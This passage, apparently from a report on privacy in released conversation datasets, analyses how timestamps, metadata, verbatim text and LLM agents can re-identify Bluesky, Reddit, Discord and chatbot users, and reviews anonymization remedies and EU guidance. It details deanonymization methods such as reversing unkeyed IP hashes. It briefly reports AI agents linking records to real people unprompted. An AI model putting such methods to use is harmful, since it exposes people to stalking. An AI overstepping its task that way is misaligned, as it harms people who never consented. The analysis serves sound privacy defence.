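|---|---|---|---|---|---|
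| second | 0.000005 | 50 | 0.00025 | almost 0 | 2 |
| minute | 0.0003 | 3,000 | 0.9 | almost 0 | 2 |
| hour | 0.018 | 178,000 | 3,200 | 1.0 | 5 |
| day | 0.35 | 3.5 million | 1.2 million | 151,000 | 16 |

If timestamps are precise to the second, two posts are enough to identify an account, and only about one search in 4,000 would turn up a wrong one. If they are precise to the hour, four posts match one wrong account on average, and five match almost none. If they give only the date, posts from fifteen different days match an average of 1.5 wrong accounts, and posts from sixteen match about 0.5.

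The row for minutes describes the Pisa dataset. Failla and Rossetti removed the seconds from the post times but gave all of a person's posts the same number, and the average account had 57 posts. An attacker who matched the times of two posts would be left with about one wrong account, and matching three would leave practically none. Bluesky was also much smaller when they collected the data, so an attacker would have had fewer accounts to rule out. Removing the seconds therefore protected almost nobody who had posted more than a few times.

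*A Blue Start* (2025), which describes a dataset of who follows whom on Bluesky, concedes that someone could re-identify every user with enough effort, but argues that this would take about as much work as collecting the data again from the API. This is a fair defence of releasing a list of follows that anyone can still look up. It is weaker for a dataset that contains posts people have since deleted, or labels a researcher has added, such as "depressed" or "extremist", because an attacker could not get these from the platform.

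### How real accounts differ from the calculation

The formula assumes that all accounts are equally active and post independently of one another. Neither assumption is true, and the resulting errors matter more for coarse timestamps than for exact ones.

More people post in the evening and during big events. If twice as many people are posting, matching one timestamp to the second leaves 100 wrong accounts instead of 50, and matching two still leaves almost none. If timestamps are precise only to the hour, each match leaves roughly twice the share of wrong accounts, so four matches leave about 16 instead of one.

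A minority of users also write most of the posts. In an extreme case, one million of the ten million accounts would write all of them. Knowing the exact second of two posts would still be enough to single out an account, but an attacker who knew only the hour of each post would need to match eight posts rather than five. Dates would be nearly useless, because each active account would post on almost 99% of days, and singling one out would take more than a thousand matching days.

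Some accounts are also hard to tell apart because they post at the same times. Fans of the same team post when it scores, colleagues post during the same lunch break, and some organisations schedule posts for exactly nine o'clock. If two accounts always post at the same times, an attacker can't separate them, however many timestamps they compare.

Other departures help the attacker. The formula uses only the moments when someone posted, but a complete history also shows when they did not. If a dataset gave only the dates of posts by the evenly active accounts in the original example, an attacker would need about six weeks to collect fifteen days with a post, but could single out a typical account in less than a month by also using the days without one. Attackers usually have other clues too. If a single match leaves 50 candidates, for example, the language of the posts can narrow them to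 a handful.

### Tests with real timestamps

The Australian travel data is a real example of the calculation. It covered 15.2 million cards and recorded to the second when passengers touched a reader. Rubinstein and Culnane got the exact times of some of their own trips from their online accounts and searched the data for those times. One time left 48 possible cards for Rubinstein and 59 for Culnane, although both had travelled at busy hours. Adding a second time left one card each. The first counts are close to the table's figure of 50 partly by luck, since they depend on how many people touch a reader in a given second, but the formula predicts the drop from about 50 to one.

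Culnane and colleagues also found a stranger's card with the help of Twitter. Anthony Carbines, a member of the state parliament who later agreed to serve as an example, often tweeted about train journeys. Three tweets mentioning different stations were enough to pick out one card, even with only dates and approximate hours. Because the tweets also gave places, they were more revealing than times alone. Carbines had posted them publicly under his own name, and the details in them identified him in a different dataset that also showed where he had travelled on other days.

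Ito, Hsu and Ogata (2026), in *The Third-Party Access Effect*, tested whether timestamps can identify people without location data. They took records from learning software, reduced the timestamps to the minute, and measured how often a few of them, chosen at random, matched only one learner. Four timestamps singled out 91.3% of 752 pupils at a Japanese secondary school. The share was much lower in two larger datasets. With more timestamps, it levelled off below 60% among 115,000 users of the language app Duolingo and below 30% among 298,000 people preparing for an English exam.

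Ito and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the larger number of learners. Another likely reason is that one lesson produces many records within a few minutes, so several of the chosen times may come from the same sitting and add little identifying information. Microblog posts also come in bursts, for instance during an argument, and three replies written within two minutes identify their author less well than three posts from different weeks.

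Rounding the times to the date protected almost everyone in three of the four datasets, even against an attacker who knew eight dates. It didn't protect several students in the smallest dataset, which came from a university course with 51 participants who didn't use the software every day. A small Mastodon server would have the same problem, because rounding protects people only if many others were active on the same days.

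Ito and colleagues also surveyed 19 university students. None had known that someone could trace coded logs to a person, and five became less willing to share theirs after learning of the risk. The group is tiny, but the answers suggest that a request for consent to release "coded" data leaves out a risk people would want to know about.

Matching post times can also link a person's accounts on different sites. Goga, Lei and colleagues, in *Exploiting Innocuous Activity for Correlating Users Across Sites*, compared the Flickr accounts of people in San Francisco with 75,747 Twitter accounts from the same area, using tweets collected in 2012. They counted how often a photo and a tweet appeared within one second of each other. At a threshold that let through 1% of wrong accounts, about 750 for each person, the test found only 13% of the right ones. Few people used an app that posted to both sites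 at once, and without one the times rarely coincided. But for every person with more than four coinciding times, the right account ranked first. Someone who cross-posts from a named account to a pseudonymous one is therefore easy to find, even if they tried the app only briefly.

### Posting habits

An attacker can also link two accounts that never posted on the same day by comparing their posting habits. A posting-time profile records the share of a person's posts in each hour of the day and on each day of the week. The baker's profile might show many posts around six in the morning during weeks of night shifts. Rounding timestamps to the hour doesn't remove this pattern.

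*Digital Stylometry* (2016) tested ways to match the Twitter and Facebook accounts of 5,612 people. One method used only the month, day of the month, weekday and hour of each post. It was less accurate than matching on language but far better than the baseline. *Invisible Trails?* (2026), which used the times of posts by 10,655 Twitter users, found that matching becomes harder when many people post within a short period. Even people who posted less often were identifiable to some extent.

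*Beyond Screen Time* (Schmitt, Gieseler and colleagues, 2026), the most recent study, used data from phones rather than microblogs. It analysed 4.6 million records of people opening apps, from 1,972 participants in three groups. When the researchers tried to match an unlabelled record to its owner, their first guess was right in 15–22% of cases. Random guessing would have been right in less than 1% of cases, even in the smallest group, which had 243 people. The records also showed which apps people had opened, so matching by times alone would probably have been less accurate.

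Profiles are much weaker evidence than a few exact times. A success rate of one in five would be a poor basis for accusing someone of writing an anonymous post, and the rate would fall further among millions of accounts. But a stalker could still use the matches to make a short list of accounts to check by hand.

### Follower counts and account dates

In *You Are Your Metadata*, Perez, Musolesi and Stringhini (2018) tested whether a program could match tweets to Twitter accounts using only metadata. They collected tweets from October 2015 to January 2016 and used 200 from each account. They trained the program on 70% of the tweets, labelled by account, and had it match the rest. Among 10,000 accounts, it was right 96.7% of the time. This result is easy to mistake for evidence about posting times.

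The program achieved this with the day, minute and second of the account's creation, which Twitter attached to every tweet. All tweets from an account share these values and hardly any other account has the same ones, so they work almost like a user ID. With the complete creation time, accuracy rose to 99.98%. The hour when someone posted a tweet, by contrast, was one of the least informative fields the researchers examined.

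More surprisingly, they found that fields that change over time can also identify an account. The number of accounts a person followed, alone, identified the right account in only 14.6% of cases. Adding the number of followers raised this to 83.7%, and adding the number of public lists that included the account raised it to 92.5%. Few accounts share the same combination of these numbers, even though none of them looks like an identifier.

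The set-up made the task easier than it would be for most attackers. Every tweet came from one of the 10,000 accounts, so the program only had to choose among them. The researchers also split the tweets at random between training and testing, so the training data usually included tweets from the same account in the same weeks, when its follower count was almost the same. An attacker comparing an old dataset with today's profiles would do worse, unless they had a copy of the profiles from that time.

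Perez and colleagues then tried rounding the numbers, for instance from 1,592 to 1,600. In a test with 1,000 accounts, accuracy stayed above 95% after they had altered 60% of the training data, and rounding gave little protection until they applied it to all the data. Leaving these fields out works better for a dataset of conversations, since training a chatbot doesn't require the baker's follower count. Failla and Rossetti were right not to collect registration dates. X's user IDs pose the same risk, because they contain the registration date even if the dataset has no column for it.

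### Releasing only post IDs

Some datasets contain only post IDs, as Twitter used to require of researchers, so anyone who fetches the text later gets only the posts that still exist. Users can therefore keep a post out of later downloads by deleting it, without knowing about the dataset or contacting anyone.

Releasing only post IDs handles deletion better than releasing the text, but it works only because each ID points to the live post, which shows the poster's name. A list of IDs therefore provides no anonymity while the posts are up, and the releaser should not call the data anonymised.

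Deleting a post does not remove the copies that recipients fetched earlier. The post's ID also stays in the list and reveals roughly when the post appeared. On Bluesky the post ID also contains the user ID, so the list still shows that this account once posted there. If the list consists of posts about depression, readers can infer a good deal about the person from that alone.

In dialogue data, each deleted post leaves a gap in a conversation. If people have deleted 10% of posts, independently of one another, 81% of two-post exchanges and 73% of three-post threads remain complete. Two developers who fetch the same list of posts a year apart will train on different data, which makes it harder to check each other's results. Fetching can also be expensive, as researchers found when Twitter began to charge. It is more practical on Bluesky because the API is public.

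### What the defences cost a dialogue dataset

A developer training a chatbot on conversations needs to know which post answers which, but seldom who wrote them or when. Several defences against identification would therefore do little harm to chatbot training, even though they would ruin a study of how news spreads.

| Defence | What an attacker can still use | Cost to a dialogue dataset |
|---|---|---|
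| One random code per person | All of a person's times together | None |
| A new code in each thread | The times and shape of a single thread | A model can't learn how one person writes in different threads |
| A new code for each post | Times, and links between posts | Nobody can tell whether the first speaker returns later in the thread |
| Times rounded to the day | Patterns of active days, if a code connects them | Very little |
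| No times except the year | Original post IDs, if they remain | Remarks about "today" lose their context |
| No reply links | Times and codes | The prompts and responses come apart |
| Post IDs only | Everything, while the post is up | Gaps, and the cost of fetching |

Giving each user a new code in each thread is better than giving them a new code for each post. Like the labels "speaker A" and "speaker B" in a transcript, codes that stay the same within a thread let a model learn that the person who asked the question is the one saying thanks. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues produce such codes by hashing the user ID with the secret key and the content of the thread, so an attacker who identifies the baker in one thread can't use the code to find the baker's posts in others.

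New codes do little good if the exact times remain, because the reply links connect the times to each other. Suppose an attacker knows the exact second when a post appeared and the exact second when a reply to it appeared. On the platform in the example, about 50 posts appear each second, and if 37% of them are replies, as in the Pisa data, about 18 replies appear in the same second as the known reply. If replies are equally likely to arrive at any moment in the hour after a post, each of the 18 has a one in 3,600 chance of answering a post from the right second, so the expected number of wrong pairs is 0.005. A single exchange is therefore enough to find both people, even if every post has its own code. With times to the minute, the expected number of wrong pairs rises to about 18, but a third post in the thread would rule out most of them.

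Removing the reply links would prevent this, but a dataset of unconnected posts has little value for teaching a model to answer. A developer loses almost nothing by removing the timestamps, except for the year, which helps a model interpret remarks about a president or a new phone.

Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues replaced the times with each message's position in the overall order. This reveals much less than exact times, but it still gives some information about when messages were posted. If one post mentions a goal in a match and another, a hundred places later, complains about the final whistle, every message between them was posted in that interval. A dialogue dataset needs the order only within each thread, so whoever releases it can shuffle the threads to remove this clue.

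Reply links can also identify a thread, even without timestamps. *FUBU-EPSTEIN* leaves out the text, original IDs and exact times, but warns that large or well-documented chains of posts may still have a recognisable structure. For example, a thread with 900 direct replies, one of which has 340 replies of its own, may be the only one like it on the platform. Whoever releases the dataset can hide this structure by breaking large threads into separate conversations of two to five posts. A model trained on them then has less of the earlier discussion as context, which matters little for simple questions but more for long arguments.

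For most dialogue datasets, it is sensible to remove all original IDs and profile fields, give speakers new labels in each thread, reduce timestamps to the year, and keep the reply links within short conversations. A releaser who also wants to honour deletions can keep a private table linking released posts to their original IDs, check regularly for deleted posts, and publish a new version without them. Anyone who obtained the table could identify everyone in the dataset, so the releaser has to guard it as carefully as the original data. None of these measures changes what the baker wrote, and if the wording is intact, an attacker can ignore the metadata and paste the reply into a search engine.

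## Whether the text of posts can be made anonymous

Suppose a releaser removes every ID, username and timestamp from a dataset and relabels the speakers in each thread. The baker's reply is now a remark by "speaker B" about an overproofed loaf, working nights and a fridge. Anyone trying to identify speaker B can search for the exact words. If that fails, they can use the facts and writing style in the text to work out who wrote it. That used to take a skilled investigator hours, but AI models can now do it in minutes.

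### Searching for the exact words

It is very unlikely that anyone else has written the same 18 words as the baker's reply, so a search for them could lead to the baker's account. Ayers, Caputi and colleagues (2018), in *Don't quote me*, tested whether quoted tweets could be traced this way, using 112 health papers from 2015 and 2016 that had analysed Twitter posts. Of these, 81 quoted at least one tweet, and in 68 of the 81 (84%) a search for the quoted words led to at least one of the accounts. Only one of the 112 papers reported getting consent to disclose identifying information.

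The 84% figure counts papers rather than tweets, so a typical tweet may be harder to trace. *Reporting and discoverability of tweets quoted in published scholarship* (2022) examined 2,667 tweets quoted in education research and traced about half to their authors. Many researchers still quote posts word for word. *Reporting of Ethical Considerations in Qualitative Research Utilizing Social Media Data* found 76 health studies that reproduced posts, 52 of which used only verbatim quotations.

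Unlike a research paper, which quotes a handful of people, a dataset quotes everyone in it. An attacker who has a copy of the platform's posts, which any developer can now download from Bluesky, can identify people without a search engine by using software to compare every row of the dataset with the copy. Very short posts such as "Thanks!" are safer because thousands of people have written them, but a distinctive post in the same thread can still reveal who wrote them.

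Rewording helps if the releaser does it thoroughly. Reagle (2022), in *Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research*, tried to find the original posts behind 22 research reports about Reddit. Three quoted posts verbatim, and 19 claimed to have reworded them. Reagle found sources for all three verbatim reports and for 11 of the 19 others. The phrases traced were 38 of 41 verbatim quotations and about 53 of 135 reworded ones.

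In one report, the only change to a 20-word phrase was an added adjective, and in another, only the punctuation was different. A third report's quotations were reworded well enough that a search would not find them, but the report included the titles of the threads they came from. Disguises that held up were usually in reports that rephrased more heavily or drew on a dozen or more forums, and some researchers had searched for their own reworded quotations before publishing. One researcher had tested each phrase on Google, but Reagle still found 12 of that report's 17 sources, helped by limiting the search to Reddit and to the year given in the report.

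Reagle also found posts that their writers had since deleted, because an outside archive had kept them. Reagle searched mostly by hand, so tools that match meaning rather than wording would probably find more of the reworded posts today.

### Working out who wrote it

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can identify people from what they write, without usernames or links. An attacker can decline to guess when unsure, so the results need two measures. Precision is the share of guesses that are right, and recall is the share of findable people the attacker correctly identifies. If 100 people could be found and an attacker names 50 and gets 45 right, precision is 90% and recall is 45%.

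Researchers started with 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had revealed their identities by linking to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers from summaries of these users' posts, then gave the summaries to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 people (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. In nearly all the other cases it declined to guess. Each profile cost between $1 and $4 to process.

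Further tests set language models against a classical method, adapted from a well-known attack on film ratings that Netflix had published without names. The classical method compares lists of attributes, such as cities and employers. The table gives recall at 99% precision, where only one guess in a hundred is wrong:

| Task | Candidates | Classical method | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a LinkedIn user's Hacker News account | 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
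| Match a Reddit user's posts in the largest film community to their posts in smaller ones | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |
| Match a Reddit user's comments from before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | almost none | about a third |

The result for film communities is low because the models were given only opinions about films, and almost half of the users had mentioned only one film in both places. At a less strict precision of 90%, recall was 3.1% for users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more. People who write more under one label are therefore much easier to match, which is another reason to give speakers new labels in each thread.

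These figures may be too high for ordinary accounts. People who link to their LinkedIn pages are not trying to hide, and they probably say more about their work than someone with a secret account would. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the 338 edited profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. The two halves of one Reddit account also resemble each other more than a person's official account resembles their secret one. But researchers can only check an attack's results for people whose identities they already know, so any such test has some of this bias.

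In the table's tests, every person also had a matching account among the candidates. A real attacker often looks for someone who isn't there, and every name the attack then returns is wrong. If a share $\pi$ of the people have a match, precision is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + \pi m + (1-\pi) f}$$

where $t$ is the share of people with a match whom the attack identifies correctly, $m$ is the share of them whom it matches to the wrong account, and $f$ is how often it names an account for someone who has none. Take invented values of 45% for $t$ and 0.5% for both $m$ and $f$. If everyone has a match, precision is about 99%. If only one person in a hundred has one, precision falls to 47%, although the attack is just as good as before.

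An attacker can choose to guess only when very sure. Lermen and colleagues calculated that, even if only one Reddit user in 10,000 had a match, the attack could still identify at least 9% of the users who had one, with 90% of its guesses correct. Most people in a large dataset might therefore be safe from this attack, while a minority who reveal a lot would be easy to identify.

### Later tests

Lermen and colleagues withheld their code to prevent misuse, so other teams have tested the same idea with their own methods. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on the Netflix ratings in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. In the test with the least information per person, the agents recovered 79.2% of identities, compared with 56.0% for a classical method. The agents sometimes linked records to people without being asked, so a researcher who uses one to analyse a dataset could learn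 names by accident.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) had a language model write 822 fictional interviews based on public facts about real people, so they knew who each interview was about. The five best set-ups each identified 47–48% of the people. Two of the five used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the provider's safeguards. The hardest step was finding a page about the person. When the right name appeared in the search results, the models identified the person 91% of the time. People with little about them online should therefore be much safer than these 822, who had all introduced themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to pages about themselves.

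All these attacks relied on a profile or a long conversation, but much less text can now be enough. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the user behind 31% of Reddit comments from the comment alone. Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, did so for 17%. The comments postdate Opus 5.5's release, so that model cannot have memorised them, though it may have learned their authors' writing styles from older comments.

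This result weakens the case for relying on new speaker labels in each thread. The attribution rate may well be lower for single Bluesky posts, which are short, because longer texts were easier to attribute. But the earlier advice to relabel speakers assumed that a single exchange reveals little about who wrote it, which is no longer true for a growing share of writers.

### What the remedies achieve

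The usual remedy is to run a program that removes names, places, e-mail addresses and the like. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, compared this with stronger treatments on 53 real interview transcripts that an AI agent had already traced to particular people. Three AI models then tried to identify the speakers again. "Information kept" is the share of the links between speakers' backgrounds and what they said that a reader could still recover:

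| Treatment | Speakers still identified, of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Removing names and other identifiers | 26–40 | 96% |
| AI rewrite with detailed instructions | 23–33 | 97% |
| AI rewrite with brief instructions | 11–18 | 87% |
| Earlier AI anonymiser, which checks what a reader could infer and rewrites again | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA, which also looks for clues particular to each text | 0–7 | 72–76% |
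| Random word changes, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |
| Random word changes, loosest setting | 4–10 | 59% |

Removing names does little to anonymize text because most of the identifying clues are in ordinary phrases, such as a job title next to a description of a project. In Wen and Li's tests, removing names changed only 0.42% of the characters, and at least one model still identified the speaker in 85.3% of 143 sampled transcripts. The detailed instructions for having an AI rewrite the transcripts also specified what to preserve, which probably kept many of the clues. Randomly changing words under differential privacy provides a mathematical guarantee, but the setting that stopped every attack also destroyed all the information.

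Wen and Li also tried replacing real details with false ones, which cut the average success rate from 75.1% to 34.2%. Some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person. False details also make the data less suitable for research, and a chatbot trained on it might learn them as facts.

Both teams used transcripts in which a model had already identified the speaker, so their figures show how well a treatment protects people who are at risk but are little help in estimating how many people in an ordinary dataset are at risk. Interviews are long and full of personal details, but their words are usually not online. Searching for a post's exact words leads straight to the account, even if the post contains hardly any personal details. The wording of a post therefore has to change even when the content is harmless.

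A good paraphrase of the baker's reply might be "It probably proved for too long. Leaving the dough in the fridge fixed that for me." This keeps the advice but leaves out the night shifts, and searching for its exact words would not find the original post. A releaser could have an AI model do the same for millions of posts. However, according to *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026), ordinary paraphrase may preserve an author's style, and protection should cover an account's whole history. Twenty paraphrased posts that each look harmless could still identify the baker if they share a label.

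A releaser could go further and publish synthetic posts, generated by a model from the real ones. If no synthetic thread corresponds to a real one, searching for its text won't lead to a real poster, though the model may still copy an unusual detail. Having an AI write a text also seems to hide the style of the person who used it. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, the models could name the author of only 1–4% of the peer reviews that a detector had flagged as AI-generated. People who let an AI write their reviews may also have contributed fewer of their own ideas, so this isn't a direct test of whether rewriting a post with AI hides who wrote it.

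Paraphrased and synthetic posts are less useful to chatbot developers, who want reply threads because people wrote them. A model trained on rewritten threads learns how another model writes. That may be acceptable for baking advice, where the content matters most, but not for learning how people joke or argue. A developer who is satisfied with AI-written dialogue also has less reason to collect anyone's posts.

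The safest option is to release totals instead of posts, such as how many people mentioned night shifts each month. Totals are enough for some research, although those for very small groups can still expose someone. They can't be used to train a chatbot to reply, because that requires actual sentences.

### Whether a trained model leaks its posts

A developer can publish a trained model without releasing the dataset. The model might still reproduce a post word for word, reveal a fact about its author, or identify that person's writing elsewhere.

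Models are more likely to reproduce text word for word if it appears many times in their training data. A joke that thousands of accounts have copied is at much greater risk than a reply posted once. Releasing datasets adds to the risk, because a developer who combines overlapping collections without removing duplicates will train on the same post more than once.

A model can retain facts about people that it doesn't reveal at first. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) tested this with e-mails from Enron, an energy company whose staff correspondence became public after it collapsed. It reports that a model initially gave the right e-mail address for 27.0% of 757 people, and that further training raised this to 77.7%. Enron's addresses usually contained the person's name, so the model may have worked some of them out instead of remembering them. Even so, a developer who checks a model only once before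 publishing it can miss personal facts that later training brings out.

Wen and Li found that three open-weight models named the right person in 15–28% of the fictional interviews even without a web search. The models must have learned about these people during training, but probably from many kinds of web page, so the result doesn't show that they had memorised anyone's posts.

None of these studies measured how often chatbots reproduce ordinary microblog posts, so nobody can use them to estimate the baker's risk. It is probably very small for a reply that appeared once. Releasing posts exposes people far more than training on them does, because anyone who downloads a dataset can read every row, whereas someone with a model has to extract whatever it has retained, usually without knowing whether the output is a real post.

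### When the law treats text as anonymous

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, covers personal data but not anonymous data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, has published draft guidelines on when data counts as anonymous. Under its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), data is anonymous if it doesn't relate to a person, or if nobody can identify that person by means they are reasonably likely to use. The final text may differ, because the draft was open to public comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

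Identifying someone, in this sense, means distinguishing them from other people well enough to treat them differently. Finding the baker's Bluesky account would probably be enough, even if it doesn't show a real name. The risk of identification has to be insignificant in practice, though not zero, for instance because identifying someone would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and work.

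The draft builds on *EDPS v SRB*, a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from people affected by a bank's collapse and passed some of them to a consulting firm with codes in place of names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, objected that the SRB had not told these people about the firm. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that, under the approach the court endorsed, the same data can be personal for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. But the court also held that the SRB's duty to inform people depended on whether the SRB itself could identify the writers when it collected the comments, and it could.

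This ruling does not help someone who releases posts without names if the posts are still online, because other people can also link the text to accounts. Anyone who downloads the dataset can look up the baker's reply on the web, whereas the consulting firm could not look up the bank comments. The EDPB says that if anyone can get the data, or the further information needed to identify people in it, the assessment has to take that into account.

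The draft also proposes three criteria. Data that meets all of them is anonymous, and data that fails any of them needs a closer look. An open dataset containing the baker's original words would fare badly:

- No Record Isolation: no combination of values in the data is unique to one person. Almost any post of more than a few words is unique.
- No Linkage: nobody can connect the data to other information about the same person. The same sentence is on Bluesky, next to the baker's username.
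- No Inference: nobody can use the data to draw a meaningful conclusion about a particular person. Once linked to the account, the reply shows that its owner has worked nights.

Even on a closer look, the dataset isn't anonymous, because searching for a post's text takes seconds and leads to an account. For posts that a search can't find, identifying who wrote them costs a few dollars per profile, which is hardly disproportionate, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) expects AI agents to make identification cheaper still. It also warns those who release datasets against assuming that nobody has a motive to identify people. Forbidding re-identification in the download terms isn't enough either, because the EDPB doesn't treat a contract as equivalent to a legal ban.

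One identifiable person can be enough to make a whole dataset personal data, unless the releaser handles that person's data separately. But the EDPB says an attack that happens to be right about one person doesn't count if the attacker cannot tell which guess was right. With the new attacks, the attacker often can tell: Wen and Li found that, for the six strongest set-ups with web search, 89–97% of the identifications the models rated as confident were correct.

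Paraphrased posts have a better chance of counting as anonymous. Before publication, a releaser could remove posts with unusual personal details, rewrite the rest, and test whether several AI models can identify the writers. But even the best treatment in the comparison by Li and colleagues left up to seven of 53 high-risk speakers identifiable. Attacks are also improving quickly, and the EDPB says that data becomes personal again if identification becomes likely enough, which may happen long after release.

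A trained model can also contain personal data if someone can prompt it to reveal information about a particular person. The EDPB suggests comparing what people can infer from data produced with and without that person's records. If a chatbot would have recommended the fridge without the baker's reply, the recommendation reveals nothing about the baker. If it says that a particular Bluesky user once worked nights, and could do so only because of the reply, the model fails the No Inference criterion. Where this comparison is impractical, as it usually is for a large model, the draft lets developers show instead that the answer could have come from general knowledge, which is easy for the fridge advice but not for the night shifts.

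## Releasing personal conversations

Nobody can reliably anonymize the text of posts, so anyone who publishes a set of conversations has to expect it to expose some of the people in it. Developers can train on conversations without publishing them, so a reason that justifies training may not justify release.

### What release adds to training

Someone who releases a dataset of conversations can't take back the copies that others have downloaded or know how they will be used, whereas a developer building a chatbot can at least describe it. For example, a landlord might check applicants against conversations that were published five years earlier to improve spam filters, even if the licence forbids it.

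Finding a particular person is also much easier in a file than in a trained model. A jealous ex-partner who knows a nickname or a street can search for it and find every line that mentions it in about a second.

Any developer can train on an openly released dataset, so releasing one in effect permits everyone to train on it. Release therefore needs a stronger justification than training on the data privately, which doesn't let anyone else use it.

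### Several authors, one file

One participant in a conversation can't consent for the others, which is why the usable share fell from 21% of single posts to 4.6% of two-person exchanges in the earlier calculation. Replies can repeat what someone who refused had written, so honoring the refusal often means removing the whole exchange.

Conversations also reveal relationships. Who answers whom, how fast, and what they call each other can show that two people are lovers, or an employee and a boss, even if neither mentions it. Anyone who identifies one of them can then identify the other much more easily. A person who agrees to publish their conversations also exposes their sister if she signed a reply "your favourite sister".

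### Reply threads and open chat servers

Bluesky's reply threads are the most public conversations anyone has released in bulk. Van Strien released them with user IDs, and Failla and Rossetti released them without names. The users had agreed only to Bluesky's terms, and neither release gave them any say over what other people's replies revealed about them.

Discord, a chat service, is somewhat less public. Its users talk in "servers", some limited to a few friends and others open to anyone. In *Discord Unveiled*, Aquino, Bento and colleagues (2025) released 2.05 billion messages from 4.7 million accounts on open servers. They found 31,673 servers through Discord's own directory, picked a tenth at random, and used the API to download every message still there, going back to 2015. Bots wrote about 18% of the messages. The rest average roughly 356 per account, compared with 57 posts per account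 in the Pisa data.

Aquino and colleagues did not ask the members for consent. They rely on Discord's terms of use, which everyone accepts at sign-up and which, they write, treat such groups as public. They have a point, since the directory lists only servers with at least 1,000 members and lets people read messages without joining. But they also call Discord "semi-private" when they explain why it is worth studying. Someone who talks about a breakup in a channel with a few dozen regulars may know that strangers can read the messages and still not expect one of them to copy nine years of the channel.

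Before release, the researchers replaced usernames with invented ones, removed display names, and hashed the IDs of users and messages. They left the wording of messages unchanged, except to replace user IDs with their hashes. They mention no secret key, and if they used none, anyone who knows a member's user ID can hash it and find everything that person wrote on any of the 3,167 servers. This could link activity the member kept separate, such as posts on a Minecraft server and on one about depression. The files are also organised by server and carry timestamps, so even a reader without an ID can visit the server, scroll to the time of a message and see who wrote it.

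Aquino and colleagues acknowledge that no anonymisation is absolute and that people could use the data to build tools for harassment. They still made the files openly downloadable, and they suggested chatbots for particular subjects as one possible use. The data would have worked just as well for training a chatbot if each user had a different code on each server and exact times were left out.

### Chatbot logs

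A conversation with a chatbot has only one human author, so consent looks much simpler. Three well-known datasets obtained it in different ways.

ShareGPT was a browser extension that let people publish a ChatGPT conversation as a link. Users chose each conversation themselves after seeing what was in it, and no other release discussed here gave them that much control. But they published the conversations for people to read, and developers soon used conversations collected from these links to train a chatbot called Vicuna. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) found that users often disclosed information about friends, colleagues and clients in the conversations they shared, and that many pasted in whole tables of data for ChatGPT to analyse.

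Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a dataset of a million conversations from a free website where people could try 25 language models. Visitors had to accept terms of use that allowed release. The researchers say they made their "best efforts" to remove conversations containing personal information, and they left the remaining text unchanged. Each record has a conversation ID but nothing that links conversations by the same person, so a remark that identifies someone in one conversation doesn't identify them in the others.

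*WildChat* has the most careful consent procedure of the three. To build the dataset, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT's models and collected about a million conversations from some 205,000 IP addresses. Users accepted an agreement covering collection, use and sharing, then confirmed one sentence in a second window, "I agree that my data may be published or shared." This separated consent to publication from the other terms, which hardly any platform does.

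Not all users were equally free to refuse consent. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that some may have had low incomes or lived in countries where ChatGPT is banned. About a quarter of the data came from Russia and China, where people who wanted to use a good chatbot may have had few other options.

The makers ran software over the text to remove names, phone numbers, e-mail addresses and similar details in ten languages. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) found that over 70% of the queries they sampled still contained something a detector classed as personal. That figure overstates the problem, because the detector also counts company names and characters in stories. But what remained included a real passport number, and almost 15% of the queries touched on topics that such software doesn't look for, such as drug use or sexual preferences.

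Zhao and colleagues wrote that nobody could feasibly trace a conversation to an individual, since they had released only hashed IP addresses and each user's state and country. In the same paper, they concede that the hashes and browser details could link one user's conversations. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) also linked chats across different IP addresses when they seemed to come from the same user. The hashes may also be reversible. There are about 4.3 billion addresses in IPv4, the older but still common format. A laptop that hashes 43 million IDs in a minute could hash them all in under two hours and match the results to the released hashes, unless the dataset's makers added a secret key.

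WildChat's makers removed more personal details after researchers warned them, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild*, and the latest version leaves out some users who asked to be removed. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* helps these removals take effect by requiring anyone who wants its data to fetch the conversations from the official dataset. The removals don't affect copies of earlier versions.

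The later uses of WildChat also show how little a releaser can foresee. In 2023 people were typing stories, some of them erotic, into a free chatbot. By 2026 scholars were analysing those stories as fiction, and Anthropic was using the conversations to test a research tool. A later version with 4.8 million conversations has a licence allowing any use with attribution, according to *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026). The users agreed to publication, so none of this breaks a promise, but few can have expected these uses.

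### Interviews with 125 scientists

In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) published transcripts of 1,250 interviews that its model Claude had conducted about how people use AI at work. The company had recruited the participants, 125 of whom were scientists, through websites for paid online tasks. All participants had agreed to the public release of their transcripts, and Anthropic had removed some identifying details.

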